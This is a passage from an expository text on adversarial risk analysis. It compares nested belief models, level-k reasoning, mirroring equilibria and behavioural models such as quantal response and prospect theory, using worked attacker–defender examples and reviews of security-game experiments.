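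The last step also works only under a condition: finding an equilibrium tells him what she expects only if she is looking for one too and finds the same one. Rios and Rios Insua point out that the same endless chain of beliefs arises in game theory, which avoids it by assuming common knowledge. Both approaches therefore have to end the chain somehow, and Myerson's objection is serious if every way of ending it without common knowledge is arbitrary.

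### Stopping where the information runs out

Rios and Rios Insua's own answer is to build nested models. The attacker derives his forecast of the defender's choice from her decision problem. That problem includes her forecast of his choice, which he derives from his own problem as she sees it, and so on. Each level needs new distributions for one player's utilities and probabilities. When he has nothing left to base them on, he stops and puts a distribution directly on the next choice in the chain, using a noninformative one if he knows nothing about that choice.

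He can also stop with a rule of thumb, as Rios and Rios Insua do in their example of the defender who secretly divides her resources between two sites. Their chain ends with an imagined attacker who strikes whichever site he thinks is weaker and learns nothing from seeing her move resources.

They require the closing distribution to pass a sensitivity test. If changing the distribution changes the recommended act, the player still lacks information that matters and should collect it.

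In the two-site game, the attacker still thinks that losing site 1 would cost the defender *v* ~ U(1, 5). He now also thinks she knows that the sites are worth 3 and 1 to him, but he has no idea what she thinks he expects her to do. Let *q* be the probability that she thinks he assigns to her guarding site 1, with *q* ~ U(0, 1). She expects him to attack site 1 whenever *q* is below 0.75, so *r* is 0.75. She guards site 1 when *r* is above 1/(1 + *v*), which is true for every *v* in the range. She is therefore certain to guard site 1, so he should attack site 2, whereas he attacked site 1 when he put the uniform distribution on *r* itself.

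The new recommendation, to attack site 2, looks fairly robust. If *r* were 1/3, she would guard site 1 whenever *v* was above 2, which has probability 3/4, and he would be indifferent between the sites. So site 2 is the better attack for any *r* above 1/3, which holds for many distributions of *q* besides the uniform one. But if he models two more levels on the same assumptions and puts the uniform distribution there, he finds that she thinks he is certain she will guard site 1. She therefore expects him to attack site 2 and guards it, so he should attack site 1 after all.

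Modelling another level of beliefs only replaces the closing distribution with a more definite one, so a test that allowed every possible closing distribution would also cover all the deeper levels. In the two-site game, no recommendation could pass such a test, because each attack is the best response to some forecast. The attacker has to restrict the test to distributions he finds credible, and he needs some evidence about the defender to choose them.

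### The air-marshal example

In other contests the chain of beliefs hardly matters. Rios and Rios Insua's example of undercover marshals on passenger flights seems to be one, although they don't present it that way.

The defender, who is the supported player here, decides whether to put marshals on all flights. These are her own utilities and probabilities:

| | Utility if a hijacking succeeds | Utility otherwise | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
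|---|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 0 | 80 | 0.1 |
| No marshals | 10 | 100 | 0.8 |

She thinks the threat comes from one of two classes of terrorist. A failed hijacking has utility 0 for both. The other inputs are uncertain, and those with a peak in the table have triangular distributions.

| | Class I | Class II |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this class | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Utility of a successful hijacking | 50 to 100, peak at 100 | 0 to 100, peak at 100 |
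| Utility of not trying | 0 to 50, peak at 0 | 0 to 100, peak at 0 |
| His chance of success against marshals | 0 to 0.5, uniform | 0 to 0.5, peak at 0 |
| His chance of success without marshals | 0.5 to 1, uniform | 0.5 to 1, peak at 1 |
| His probability that there are marshals | from his model of her | about 0.75 |

She has no information about how a class II terrorist would analyse her problem, so she judges his forecast directly, with a beta distribution that has parameters 75 and 25. She thinks a class I terrorist can put himself in her position, so for him she goes one level deeper:

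1. She draws the utilities and success chances that he might ascribe to her. She also needs the probability of an attempt that he thinks she has in mind. She knows nothing about this, so she draws it from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and the chain ends there.
2. For each draw, she works out whether a defender with those inputs would use marshals. The share of draws in which the answer is yes is her best guess at his forecast. To allow for error, she puts a beta distribution around it, with parameters that add up to 10.
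3. She draws his forecast from that distribution and his own utilities and success chances from the ones in the table, and works out whether he would attempt a hijacking.

With 10,000 draws, Rios and Rios Insua find that a class I terrorist makes an attempt with probability 0.84 and a class II terrorist with probability 0.39. The pooled probability is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75. We can check the last step by hand:

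- marshals: 0.75 × (0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 80) + 0.25 × 80 = 54 + 20 = 74
- no marshals: 0.75 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) + 0.25 × 100 = 21 + 25 = 46

Rios and Rios Insua report 74.0 and 45.9, and rounding in the attack probabilities explains the difference. She should use marshals.

They report no sensitivity test for this example, but one is easy to do. If the probability of an attempt is π, using marshals is worth 80 − 8π and using none is worth 100 − 72π. Marshals are therefore better when π is above 20/64, or about 0.31.

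The closing distribution affects π only through the class I terrorist's forecast of marshals. He would be most deterred if he were certain that they were on board. In that case, if success is worth *U* to him and his chance of it is *p*, he makes an attempt when *Up* is greater than his utility for not trying. This has probability 1 − (1 − *Up*/50)². With *m* = *U*/100, averaging over *p* gives *m* − *m*²/3. The mean of *m* is 0.833 and the mean of *m*² is 0.708, so he still makes an attempt with probability 0.833 − 0.708/3, or about 0.60.

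The pooled probability would then be 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.56, well above 0.31. So the recommendation holds whatever the closing distribution is, and whatever else a class I terrorist believes about her reasoning. It would hold even if every terrorist belonged to class II. She could have skipped the nested level, because she thinks most terrorists so strongly prefer the prospect of a hijacking to doing nothing that their forecasts of her actions rarely change their minds.

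Myerson's circle therefore causes a problem only when the opponent's best act depends on what the opponent expects, and depends on it enough to change the supported player's own choice. Both conditions hold in the two-site game.

### Level-k reasoning

Another way to end the chain is to judge how deeply the opponent thinks. In level-k reasoning, which Stahl and Wilson developed in the 1990s, a level-0 player does not strategise, and each higher-level player best-responds to an opponent one level below. For example, a level-2 attacker assumes a level-1 defender, who in turn assumes a level-0 attacker.

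These imagined players need not resemble the real ones. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) stresses that a level-2 player's opponent may not be at level 1. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023) treats level-0 players only as beliefs in the minds of level-1 players. It also describes level-k reasoning as a family of solution concepts, one for each combination of level and assumption about level 0.

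Suppose that level-0 players in the two-site game choose either site with equal probability. At level 1 he attacks site 1 and she guards it, since these are the best responses to even odds. The higher levels follow from these:

| Level | He attacks | She guards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | site 1 | site 1 |
| 2 | site 2 | site 1 |
| 3 | site 2 | site 2 |
| 4 | site 1 | site 2 |

Players at level 5 choose as they do at level 1, so the choices repeat every four levels. Reasoning at a higher level therefore doesn't always lead to a better choice. Against a level-1 defender, a level-2 attacker goes to the open site and gains 1, while a level-4 attacker goes to the guarded site.

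Evidence about the defender's level helps the attacker. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for First-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* notes that experiments suggest people seldom reason beyond level 2 or 3. The defender guards site 1 at both level 1 and level 2, so the attacker doesn't need to know which of these she is at. If he gives probability *z* to her being at level 0 and the rest to levels 1 and 2, his probability that she guards site 1 is 1 − *z*/2. He should attack site 2 as long as *z* is below one half.

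This depends on what level-0 players do, though. Suppose the defender thinks that a level-0 attacker, who doesn't strategise, attacks the more valuable site, site 1, only one time in five. A level-1 defender then guards site 2, so a level-2 attacker should attack site 1.

Wang finds similar reversals in a simplified form of poker that the mathematician Émile Borel analysed in 1938. Bart and Lisa each put in one unit and draw a private number between 0 and 1. Bart folds or bets a fixed amount, which we can set at one more unit. If he bets, Lisa folds or calls, and after a call the higher number wins. Wang's formulas give these results:

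- If Bart thinks that Lisa expects him to bet only on numbers above 0.5, he expects her to call only with numbers above 0.625. He should then bet on everything, including his worst numbers.
- If he thinks that she expects him to bet on everything, he expects her to call with any number above 0.25. He should then bet only on numbers above about 0.31.

In each case Bart does roughly the opposite of what he thinks Lisa expects, and she would want to change her play if she could follow his reasoning.

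The cycle can stop if the players doubt each other enough. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (2018) proposes limiting *k* to what the decision-maker has the computing power or mental capacity for, and adding uncertainty at each level, perhaps more at the higher ones. Suppose that every imagined player in the two-site game picks the best response with probability 0.7 and the other site with probability 0.3. The attacker then never puts the probability of a guard at site 1 above 0.7, so he attacks site 1 at every level. Any error rate above a quarter has this effect. If he has reason to think she errs that often, he no longer needs to know how many levels she reasons through.

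The pilot study claims only that the method predicts how interactions turn out in aggregate, not that people reason in levels. That is enough for a regulator who cares about thousands of flights. It is less useful to an attacker who faces one defender once. Even if he knows the mix of levels among defenders, he has only a probability about this one, and it may be close to his threshold.

### A level-2 bid in a sealed-bid auction

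Bids vary by degree, so a bidder's conclusions shift gradually with her beliefs instead of flipping between two options. Banks and colleagues apply level-k reasoning to a sealed-bid auction for a first edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book on game theory. The supported player is a level-2 bidder. She thinks her only rival is a level-1 bidder, who assumes that the supported player bids without strategy.

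Suppose she thinks he gives probability (*d*/200)⁹ to her bidding less than *d* dollars, for *d* between 0 and 200. If the book is worth *A* to him and he bids *a*, his expected profit is

$$(A-a)\left(\frac{a}{200}\right)^9$$

The derivative is zero when 9(*A* − *a*) = *a*, so he bids 90 per cent of his value.

She doesn't know *A*, but gives it a triangular distribution from $140 to $200 with a peak at $170. His bid then has a triangular distribution from $126 to $180 with a peak at $153. For a bid *x* above $153, she wins with probability 1 − (180 − *x*)²/1458, where 1458 is 54 × 27. The book is worth $175 to her, so she maximises

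$$(175-x)\left[1-\frac{(180-x)^2}{1458}\right]$$

With *y* = 180 − *x*, the derivative is zero when 3*y*² − 10*y* − 1458 = 0, which gives *y* ≈ 23.8, so her best bid is about $156.2. No bid below $153 is better, because her expected profit rises with her bid in that range. At her best bid, she wins with probability 0.61 and expects a profit of 18.8 × 0.61, or about $11.5.

Banks and colleagues give her best bid as $161.67. That bid wins more often, with probability 0.77, but earns only $13.33 when it does, so the expected profit is $10.3.

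This slip affects her expected profit much less than a change in the beliefs at the bottom of the chain. The distribution (*d*/200)⁹ is right if the rival is sure that she values the book at $200 and expects her to bid a random fraction of that. But Banks and colleagues describe a rival who thinks her value could be anywhere from $100 to $200. If he expects her to bid the same random fraction of her value, he expects lower bids from her. When the book is worth $170 to him, he then bids about $129 instead of $153. Her best bid falls to about $138, and her expected profit triples to about $34.5.

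Only her estimate of what he thinks the book is worth to her has changed, and that is probably the belief she has least evidence for. She has learned nothing new about what the book is worth to him. If she bids $138 and he in fact bids 90 per cent of his value, her expected profit is less than $4.

### Closing the circle by mirroring

Wang answers Myerson by keeping the circular reasoning but requiring it to be consistent. The attacker looks for a consistent forecast π of what the defender will do. To test a candidate π, he supposes that she predicts his action by working out the best response to π, using whatever values she thinks he has, and he then works out her best response to that prediction. The forecast is consistent if her best responses, averaged over everything he is unsure of, equal π. Wang calls this way of modelling an opponent who is modelling you "mirroring", and a consistent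 forecast is a mirroring fixed point.

Let ω stand for one full scenario, consisting of the defender's values and the values she ascribes to him. Let $\sigma_\omega$ be what she expects him to do in that scenario, and let BR stand for a best response. The two conditions are

$$\sigma_\omega = \mathrm{BR}_A^{\omega}(\pi), \qquad \pi = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\mathrm{BR}_D^{\omega}(\sigma_\omega)\big]$$

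When two acts are equally good, any mix of them may be a best response. Once the attacker has π, he sets this system aside and uses his own true values to choose the best attack against π.

Suppose first that the defender knows the sites are worth 3 and 1 to the attacker, and that *v* ~ U(1, 5) as before. As in Spohn's proof about players who know each other's forecasts, the only consistent probability of a guard at site 1 is 0.75. The defender then expects him at site 1 with probability 1/3, so she guards it when *v* is above 2, which has probability 0.75. His forecast is therefore the equilibrium probability again, and even after the whole analysis he is indifferent between the sites.

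Mirroring becomes useful when he thinks she is wrong about him. If she believes that site 1 is worth only 2 to him, the consistent forecast falls from 3/4 to 2/3. Since it is really worth 3 to him, he should attack it, for an expected gain of 1.

He may also be unsure what she believes. Let *w* be her estimate of what site 1 is worth to him, with *w* ~ U(1, 5), and now let π stand for the probability of a guard at site 1. In each scenario she expects him there if *w* is above π/(1 − π), and she puts the guard wherever she expects him. So π must satisfy

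$$\pi = \Pr\!\left(w > \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

The solution is π = √5/(1 + √5), or about 0.69. He should attack site 1, which is worth 0.93 to him. Her losses no longer appear in the calculation, because in each scenario she is certain where he will strike.

### How much of equilibrium comes back

Wang proves that a mirroring fixed point is a Nash equilibrium when both players' payoffs are certain. When the payoffs are uncertain but there are finitely many scenarios, Wang proves that a fixed point exists by treating it as the Nash equilibrium of a larger game, with a separate copy of each player for every scenario.

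These copies exist only in the supported player's analysis, so nobody else has to share or know the beliefs behind them. That removes the common prior, which was the least plausible part of a Bayesian game. But the first of the two conditions has the opponent best-responding, on the supported player's behalf, to the forecast the supported player actually holds, so in effect she knows that forecast. This is very close to the assumption that forced an equilibrium in Spohn's proof, and it is no easier here to explain how she would know it.

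Wang argues that mirroring and Bayesian games differ fundamentally, and illustrates this with a convoy that can take either of two routes while insurgents plant a bomb on one. The convoy's commander considers three scenarios for the payoffs. These are the probabilities of an attack on the first route under three methods:

| Method | Probability of an attack on the first route |
|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.300 |
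| Bayes-Nash equilibrium, averaged over the attacker's types | 0.301 |
| Nash equilibrium of the game with average payoffs | 0.302 |

The methods differ in principle, but these differences are too small for any commander to act on. If her true payoffs are the ones the attacker most probably ascribes to her, she is exactly indifferent between the routes under the mirroring forecast, as the attacker was in the two-site game.

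When a game has known payoffs and several equilibria, each equilibrium is a fixed point of mirroring, so the player needs some other reason to choose among them. Wang computes fixed points by starting from a guess, finding each side's best replies in simulated scenarios and repeatedly averaging the results into the forecast. The method gave the right answer in the convoy example, but Wang has no general proof that it converges.

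The method may suit an attacker who believes that the defender understands him well, except in specific ways he can describe. *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Auctions Using Mirror Equilibrium and Bayes Nash Equilibrium* extends it to bidders who differ in wealth and attitude to risk, which rivals could plausibly misjudge. If the attacker simply doesn't know what the defender expects, a consistency condition gives him a precise forecast but no new information.

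### What each approach asks the player to judge

Banks and colleagues compare the approaches by the judgements they require. Every approach requires the player's own utilities and probabilities for the results of each pair of acts. The table lists what else each approach requires.

| Approach | Further judgements |
|---|---|
| Direct forecast of an opponent who doesn't strategise | The probability of each of the opponent's acts, from records or experts |
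| Opponent's problem, with the opponent's forecast judged directly | The opponent's utilities, outcome probabilities and forecast of the player |
| One level deeper | The opponent's utilities and outcome probabilities, and the utilities, outcome probabilities and forecast that the opponent ascribes to the player |
| Opponent who seeks a Nash equilibrium | The opponent's utilities and outcome probabilities, and those that the opponent ascribes to the player |
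| Mirroring | The same as for an opponent who seeks an equilibrium, with the consistency condition supplying the forecasts |
| Standard game theory | The opponent's actual utilities and outcome probabilities, with both players' inputs assumed to be common knowledge |

In nested models and level-k reasoning, each further level replaces one forecast with three new judgements about beliefs that are progressively harder to find out about. Realistic detail requires more judgements. In the first of the two auction papers, a level-2 bidder who allows for wealth and attitudes to risk has to describe her rival's value, wealth and attitude to risk, as well as what he thinks about her value, her wealth and the fraction of her value that she will bid.

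Banks and colleagues conclude that every approach takes significant effort. A player can often reduce that effort by testing extremes before modelling the next level of beliefs, as in the marshals example. If the best act is the same whether the opponent is certain of one thing or its opposite, the player doesn't need to model what the opponent believes about it, or any deeper levels of belief that would follow.

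## Opponents who decide in other ways

To predict where the defender puts her guard, the attacker needs to know how she chooses as well as what she wants and believes. Suppose her loss would be *v* = 3 if she lost site 1, and she puts the probability of an attack there at *r* = 0.5. He should attack site 2 if she minimises her expected loss, but site 1 if she tosses a coin.

Banks and colleagues distinguish three kinds of uncertainty in a contest. Aleatory uncertainty is about chance outcomes, such as whether a lock holds once both players have acted. Epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's values, beliefs and resources, and the attacker has handled it by putting distributions on *v* and *r*. Decision-rule uncertainty, which they call concept uncertainty, is about how the opponent chooses, given those values and beliefs. The attacker would face it even if he knew *v* and *r* exactly.

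### Random choice, equilibrium play and quantal response

The simplest alternative to maximising expected utility is random choice, such as tossing a coin. But an opponent who doesn't strategise may still favour one site, and records of past nights will then give a better forecast than a probability of 0.5.

If the defender knows what the sites are worth to the attacker, her equilibrium strategy is to guard site 1 with probability 0.75, which makes him indifferent between the two sites.

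Under quantal response, a player chooses better acts more often, but not always, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The usual version is the logit formula:

$$\pi_A(d) = \frac{e^{\lambda\,\bar u_D(d)}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\lambda\,\bar u_D(d')}}$$

Here $\bar u_D(d)$ is the defender's expected utility from *d*, and λ is her precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she comes closer to always choosing the best act.

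With *v* = 3 and *r* = 0.5, her expected utility is −0.5 if she guards site 1 and −1.5 if she guards site 2. Two values of λ give opposite advice:

| Precision λ | Probability that she guards site 1 | Value of attacking site 1 | Value of attacking site 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.13 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.88 |

The best attack changes at λ = ln 3, or about 1.1.

Adding a constant to all her utilities doesn't change these probabilities, which is an advantage over the proportional rule that Paté-Cornell and Guikema used. Multiplying her utilities by a constant does change the probabilities, so a precision has meaning only relative to the scale of the utilities. A precision of 0.01 for payoffs in cents gives the same probabilities as a precision of 1 for those payoffs in dollars.

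In a quantal response equilibrium, both players choose by the logit formula and each correctly forecasts the other's probabilities. If both have a precision of 1 in the two-site game, the defender guards site 1 with probability 0.74 and the attacker attacks it with probability 0.51. The defender's probability is almost the same as in the Nash equilibrium, but the attacker's is twice its Nash value.

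The logit formula can describe a person who makes mistakes, but economists also derive it by assuming that the person always picks the best option and that the observer can't see part of the person's utilities. The attacker's earlier forecast of 0.725 was based on a defender who maximises expected utility, with *v* and *r* uncertain. A logit model of the defender with *v* = 3, *r* = 0.5 and a precision of 0.97 gives the same forecast. For a single choice it doesn't matter which description is right. But an attacker who takes a precision from experimental data and then adds wide distributions for *v* and *r* may count the same uncertainty twice.

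### Prospect theory and ambiguity aversion

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between gambles. They judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and a loss matters more to them than an equal gain (loss aversion). They also tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

Loss aversion alone does not change the defender's choice in the two-site game. Her outcomes are all losses or zero, so counting every loss double leaves the ranking of her options the same. Loss aversion could matter if she regarded a foiled attack as a gain.

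The weighting of probabilities matters more. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, use the function

$$f(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}}$$

where *p* is the true probability and *f*(*p*) is the weight a person gives it. Set δ = 1. A γ below 1 then gives the pattern in prospect theory, and a γ above 1 gives the reverse, with small probabilities underweighted. If *v* = 3, the defender guards site 1 when 3*f*(*r*) is greater than *f*(1 − *r*). The table shows what follows if the attacker thinks *r* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

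| γ | She guards site 1 if *r* is above | Probability that she guards site 1 | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.14 | 0.86 | site 2 |
| 1 (no distortion) | 0.25 | 0.75 | either |
| 1.6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | site 1 |

So it isn't enough for the attacker to know that people distort probabilities. He also has to know in which direction.

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because someone who thinks it is below 0.5 should prefer the second urn when betting on black.

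One way to model such a person is to give them a range of probabilities and assume that they choose the act whose worst expected result is best. Suppose the defender thinks *r* could be anything from 0 to 0.4. If she used the midpoint, 0.2, she would expect to lose 0.8 by guarding site 1 and 0.6 by guarding site 2, so she would guard site 2. But her worst expected losses are 1 for guarding site 1 and 1.2 for guarding site 2, so an ambiguity-averse defender would guard site 1.

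If she is willing to randomise, she can do better with the equilibrium mix, which holds her average loss to 0.75 whatever *r* is. A defender may therefore play the equilibrium because she distrusts her own forecast, even if she doesn't expect the attacker to play it.

### Combining several rules in one forecast

The attacker doesn't have to settle on one rule. If he gives rule *m* the probability $w_m$, and that rule leads to the forecast $\pi_m$, his overall forecast is the weighted average

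$$\pi_A(d) = \sum_m w_m\,\pi_m(d)$$

Ríos Insua, Banks and Ríos (2016), in *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis*, use a weighted average over the ways an opponent might decide: choosing randomly, seeking a Nash equilibrium, reasoning in levels, mirroring or following prospect theory. The weights are probabilities, so the attacker can revise them as he sees how the defender acts.

Banks and colleagues give the example of an opponent who is equally likely to be seeking an equilibrium, at level 0 or at level 1. In the two-site game, these defenders guard site 1 with probabilities 0.75, 0.5 and 1. The average is exactly 0.75, so the attacker is indifferent. More generally, if the weights on level 0 and level 1 are $w_0$ and $w_1$, the forecast is

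$$0.75 + 0.25\,(w_1 - w_0)$$

The weight on equilibrium play does not affect his choice. He should attack site 2 if he thinks she is more likely to be at level 1 than at level 0, and site 1 if he thinks level 0 is more likely.

The attacker should average over the rules the defender might follow, not use only the most likely one. Suppose he gives probability 0.4 to a defender who maximises expected utility and is certain to guard site 1, 0.3 to one who tosses a coin, and 0.3 to one who follows quantal response with λ = 0.5. The probability that the defender guards site 1 is then 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.19 = 0.74, so he should attack site 1, although he would attack site 2 if he considered only the most likely rule.

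### Predicting people in simple games

Economists have tested many of these rules on people who play a game once, without feedback. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players' Models of Other Players*, had students play symmetric games with three actions each. They found evidence for five types of player, who differed in how they modelled the others and in how reliably they found their best choice. They rejected a further type with rational expectations, who correctly anticipates how the others will play. They estimated that 17 per cent of players were at level 0, with a confidence interval from 6 to 30 per cent.

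Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled these data with nine other datasets, giving 13,863 choices in 142 games. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and scored it on the rest, so a model couldn't score well just by overfitting.

Wright and Leyton-Brown had to modify Nash equilibrium before they could test it, because in 82 per cent of the games every equilibrium gave zero probability to an action that somebody chose. They assumed that people choose at random some of the time and play the equilibrium otherwise. This model fitted the data best when the share of random choice was well over half. Even then, it predicted worse than all five behavioural models on all but two of the datasets.

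The best of the five was quantal level-k, in which people reason up to two levels and respond to their beliefs with logit errors. It generally beat models with only limited reasoning or only logit errors, so the two seem to be separate features of how people play. On the pooled data, the central estimates were 32 per cent of players at level 0, 42 per cent at level 1 and 26 per cent at level 2. Quantal cognitive hierarchy, a simpler model with only two parameters, predicted slightly better. In that model, players respond to a mix of all the levels below their own.

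Quantal level-k made the held-out choices about 10¹⁰⁹ times as likely as random guessing did. The ratio is so large because it multiplies small improvements over many choices. If the score refers to a test set of about 1,400 choices, as the description of the method implies, the model typically gave the action a player chose about 20 per cent more probability than guessing did, or 0.40 instead of 0.33 in a game with three actions. This improvement is useful to a player who faces many opponents, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one of them.

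Because a large share of players are at level 0, it is important to know how they play. Most studies assume that they choose every action equally often. In *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) searched for richer descriptions, and they cite growing evidence that many people play without strategising.

A much larger experiment gives similar results. *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024) reports 93,460 decisions by 4,900 people in 2,416 games where each player had two actions. Each model was scored on a scale where random guessing gets 0 per cent and a neural network trained on the same data gets 100. Nash equilibrium got 24 per cent, while a model with level-1 reasoning, logit errors and risk aversion got 82.

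The score rose to 97 per cent when Zhu and colleagues let the depth of reasoning, the precision and the beliefs about other players' precision vary from game to game. In complicated games, people made more errors, took longer and felt less sure of their choices. Precision therefore varies with the game, so an attacker cannot measure it in one game and use that value in another.

These results may not apply fully to the two-site game. Zhu and colleagues used only types of game with at least one equilibrium in definite choices, which excludes contests like the two-site game, in which each player wants to outguess the other.

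### Security games

Experiments on security games are closer to the problem, though the player being advised is usually the defender and the opponent is the attacker. The defender sets a probability of guarding each target. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not where the guards are, then picks a target.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, ran 11,102 such games with 547 people. Most of the games had eight targets and three guards, modelled on the terminals of Los Angeles airport. Nguyen and colleagues kept the logit formula but replaced expected utility with a weighted sum of three things a player sees about each target:

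$$w_1 x + w_2 R + w_3 P$$

Here *x* is the probability of a guard, *R* is the attacker's reward if there is no guard, and *P* is the penalty if there is one. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs is hard, so people may simply weigh the numbers in front of them. The fitted weights were −9.85 for *x*, 0.37 for *R* and 0.15 for *P*. Raising the probability of a guard by 10 percentage points therefore deterred players about as much as cutting the reward by 2.7 points, on a scale where rewards went up to 10.

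They then tested the predictions on 100 new sets of payoffs. Ordinary quantal response fitted acceptably in 8 per cent of them, and the weighted sum did in 51 per cent. That is a large improvement, but a correct model would pass this test about 95 per cent of the time.

Even an imperfect model can be good enough to act on. Nguyen and colleagues compared a defence based on their model with one designed for a perfectly rational attacker, using 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit as the attackers. The model-based defence did better for all 22 sets of payoffs, and the difference was statistically significant for 19. The model's weights came from online workers, so it had not been tuned to the experts.

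A harder test compares the model with a defence that limits the damage from an attacker's mistakes without trying to predict them. When the attackers were online workers, the model did significantly better than this defence for 13 sets of payoffs and worse for one. When they were the experts, it did better for six and worse for three. So there is strong evidence against assuming perfect rationality, but weaker evidence that a behavioural model beats a cautious defence when the opponent is skilled.

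Kar and colleagues had online workers play poachers in a park with 25 cells, nine of them guarded. When they fitted the weighted sum, it implied that players were attracted to well-guarded cells, which was plainly wrong. The weights became sensible once the model allowed for distorted probabilities. Players underweighted low and medium probabilities of meeting a ranger and overweighted high ones, the reverse of the distortion in prospect theory. The map coloured heavily guarded cells red and lightly guarded ones green, which may have encouraged this.

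Two related studies found the same conflict with prospect theory, but their results differ on how much of the theory to keep. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), an extended version of the poaching study, found that a utility function based on prospect theory predicted less accurately than the weighted sum. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, a combination of the two predicted best.

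The poaching game also showed that a model fitted to limited data can do badly. In the first round, every group faced a defence designed for the worst case. Kar and colleagues then fitted several models to the results and used each to redesign the defence. In the second round, every redesigned defence did worse than the original would have, except the one based on their own new model. On one map, the defender's average result was −5.26 with a fitted model and −0.18 with the original defence. Kar and colleagues attribute this more to the narrow range of the data than to the amount, since players in the first round had seen only a few levels of protection.

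### Attackers on a simulated network

Research on the biases of computer attackers is still at an early stage. For example, *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security* (2025) notes that there is little work on their loss aversion. Two other studies from 2025 both use data from one set of experiments, in which security professionals spent two eight-hour days attacking a simulated company network.

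In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers seldom know their chances of success, so ambiguity aversion should describe them better than theories that assume known probabilities. For example, an attacker might prefer a well-documented Windows server to a custom-built program that could be easier to break into. The researchers used a language model to turn participants' notes and network logs into sequences of actions. A second model then estimated the probability that an action showed ambiguity aversion, based on signs such as choosing a safe, familiar option over a less certain one with a higher possible reward.

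Across 1,583 observations from 29 people, the average estimate was 0.21. A similar model of loss aversion gave an average of 0.44. The ambiguity model gave probabilities above 0.5 for 15 per cent of the observations, and the loss-aversion model never did.

The averages show only that one model produces higher numbers than the other, which isn't enough to conclude, as Carney and colleagues do, that loss aversion currently explains more of the behaviour. They had no independent measure of loss aversion or ambiguity aversion, and they describe their settings as largely exploratory. The study offers a way to look for ambiguity aversion, but it doesn't yet show how common the trait is among attackers or whether it helps to predict what they do next.

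*Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (Kim, Carney and colleagues, 2025) did have independent measures, from four questionnaires that 33 participants filled in before they started. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking moved between machines more and did less broad scanning. Those who said they liked risk made more attempts to gain initial access. Kim and colleagues report that all four questionnaires predicted which techniques people used, while expertise did not.

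Both findings look weaker on closer inspection. The counts varied 3.6 times as much as the statistical model allows. Kim and colleagues say that this makes their tests more conservative, but it normally makes tests less conservative. After a standard rough correction, only two of the four questionnaires remain significant predictors, and none of the 12 reported links between a questionnaire and a particular technique is significant at the 5 per cent level. The analysis of expertise tested whether experts used more techniques overall, not whether they used different ones.

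### From small stakes to real attackers

Most of this evidence comes from students and online workers playing for small sums. In Stahl and Wilson's experiment, each point was worth two cents on average, and Kar and colleagues paid about $7.60 for five rounds spread over several weeks. A real attacker may risk prison or death and may have months to plan.

There are some reasons to expect the findings to carry over. Experts make mistakes too. Nguyen and colleagues estimated a precision of 0.91 for the intelligence personnel and 0.77 for the online workers, whereas a perfectly rational player would have infinite precision. Both groups gave the most weight to the chance of meeting a guard, then the reward, then the penalty. Wright and Leyton-Brown also cite evidence that even professional game theorists don't reliably follow Nash equilibrium. The extended study reports that the poaching model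 did well against wildlife security experts in Indonesia.

But these experts spend their careers defending things, and they were still playing a game with little at stake. The behavioural model's advantage over the cautious defence also shrank when the experts replaced the online workers. The type of student may matter as well. One of the two datasets on which equilibrium did comparatively well was Stahl and Wilson's, and Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that this may be because its players were senior finance and accounting students.

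The size of the stakes alone can change the advice. Suppose the defender in the two-site game, with *v* = 3, follows quantal level-k with Wright and Leyton-Brown's central estimates. If one unit of loss is worth 5 cents to her, she guards site 1 with probability 0.70, so the attacker should attack it. If a unit is worth 10 cents, the probability is 0.77 and he should attack site 2. With very large stakes, nearly everyone above level 0 finds the best response, and the probability approaches 0.84. However, nobody fitted the model to stakes of that size, and fear or time pressure could make people less precise when more depends on their choice.

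Laboratory players also see the rewards, penalties and probabilities on a screen, so researchers know most of the other inputs and can study the decision rule separately. A real attacker has to estimate these quantities and may belong to a group that argues about them, which could correct individual errors or make them worse. Carney and colleagues' participants faced no serious penalty for being caught, so they had less reason to avoid unfamiliar targets than a criminal would.

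The experiments therefore support doubting perfect rationality more strongly than they support any particular λ or γ. An analyst can start with a mixture that includes limited reasoning and logit errors, and give more weight to precise play if the opponent is skilled and has time to plan. It is hard to do much better in advance. *A Case Study on the Use of Representativeness Bias as a Defense* (2025) points out that a defender under attack usually has data on the attacker's actions but no direct measure of the biases behind them.

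## Updating the model from observed actions

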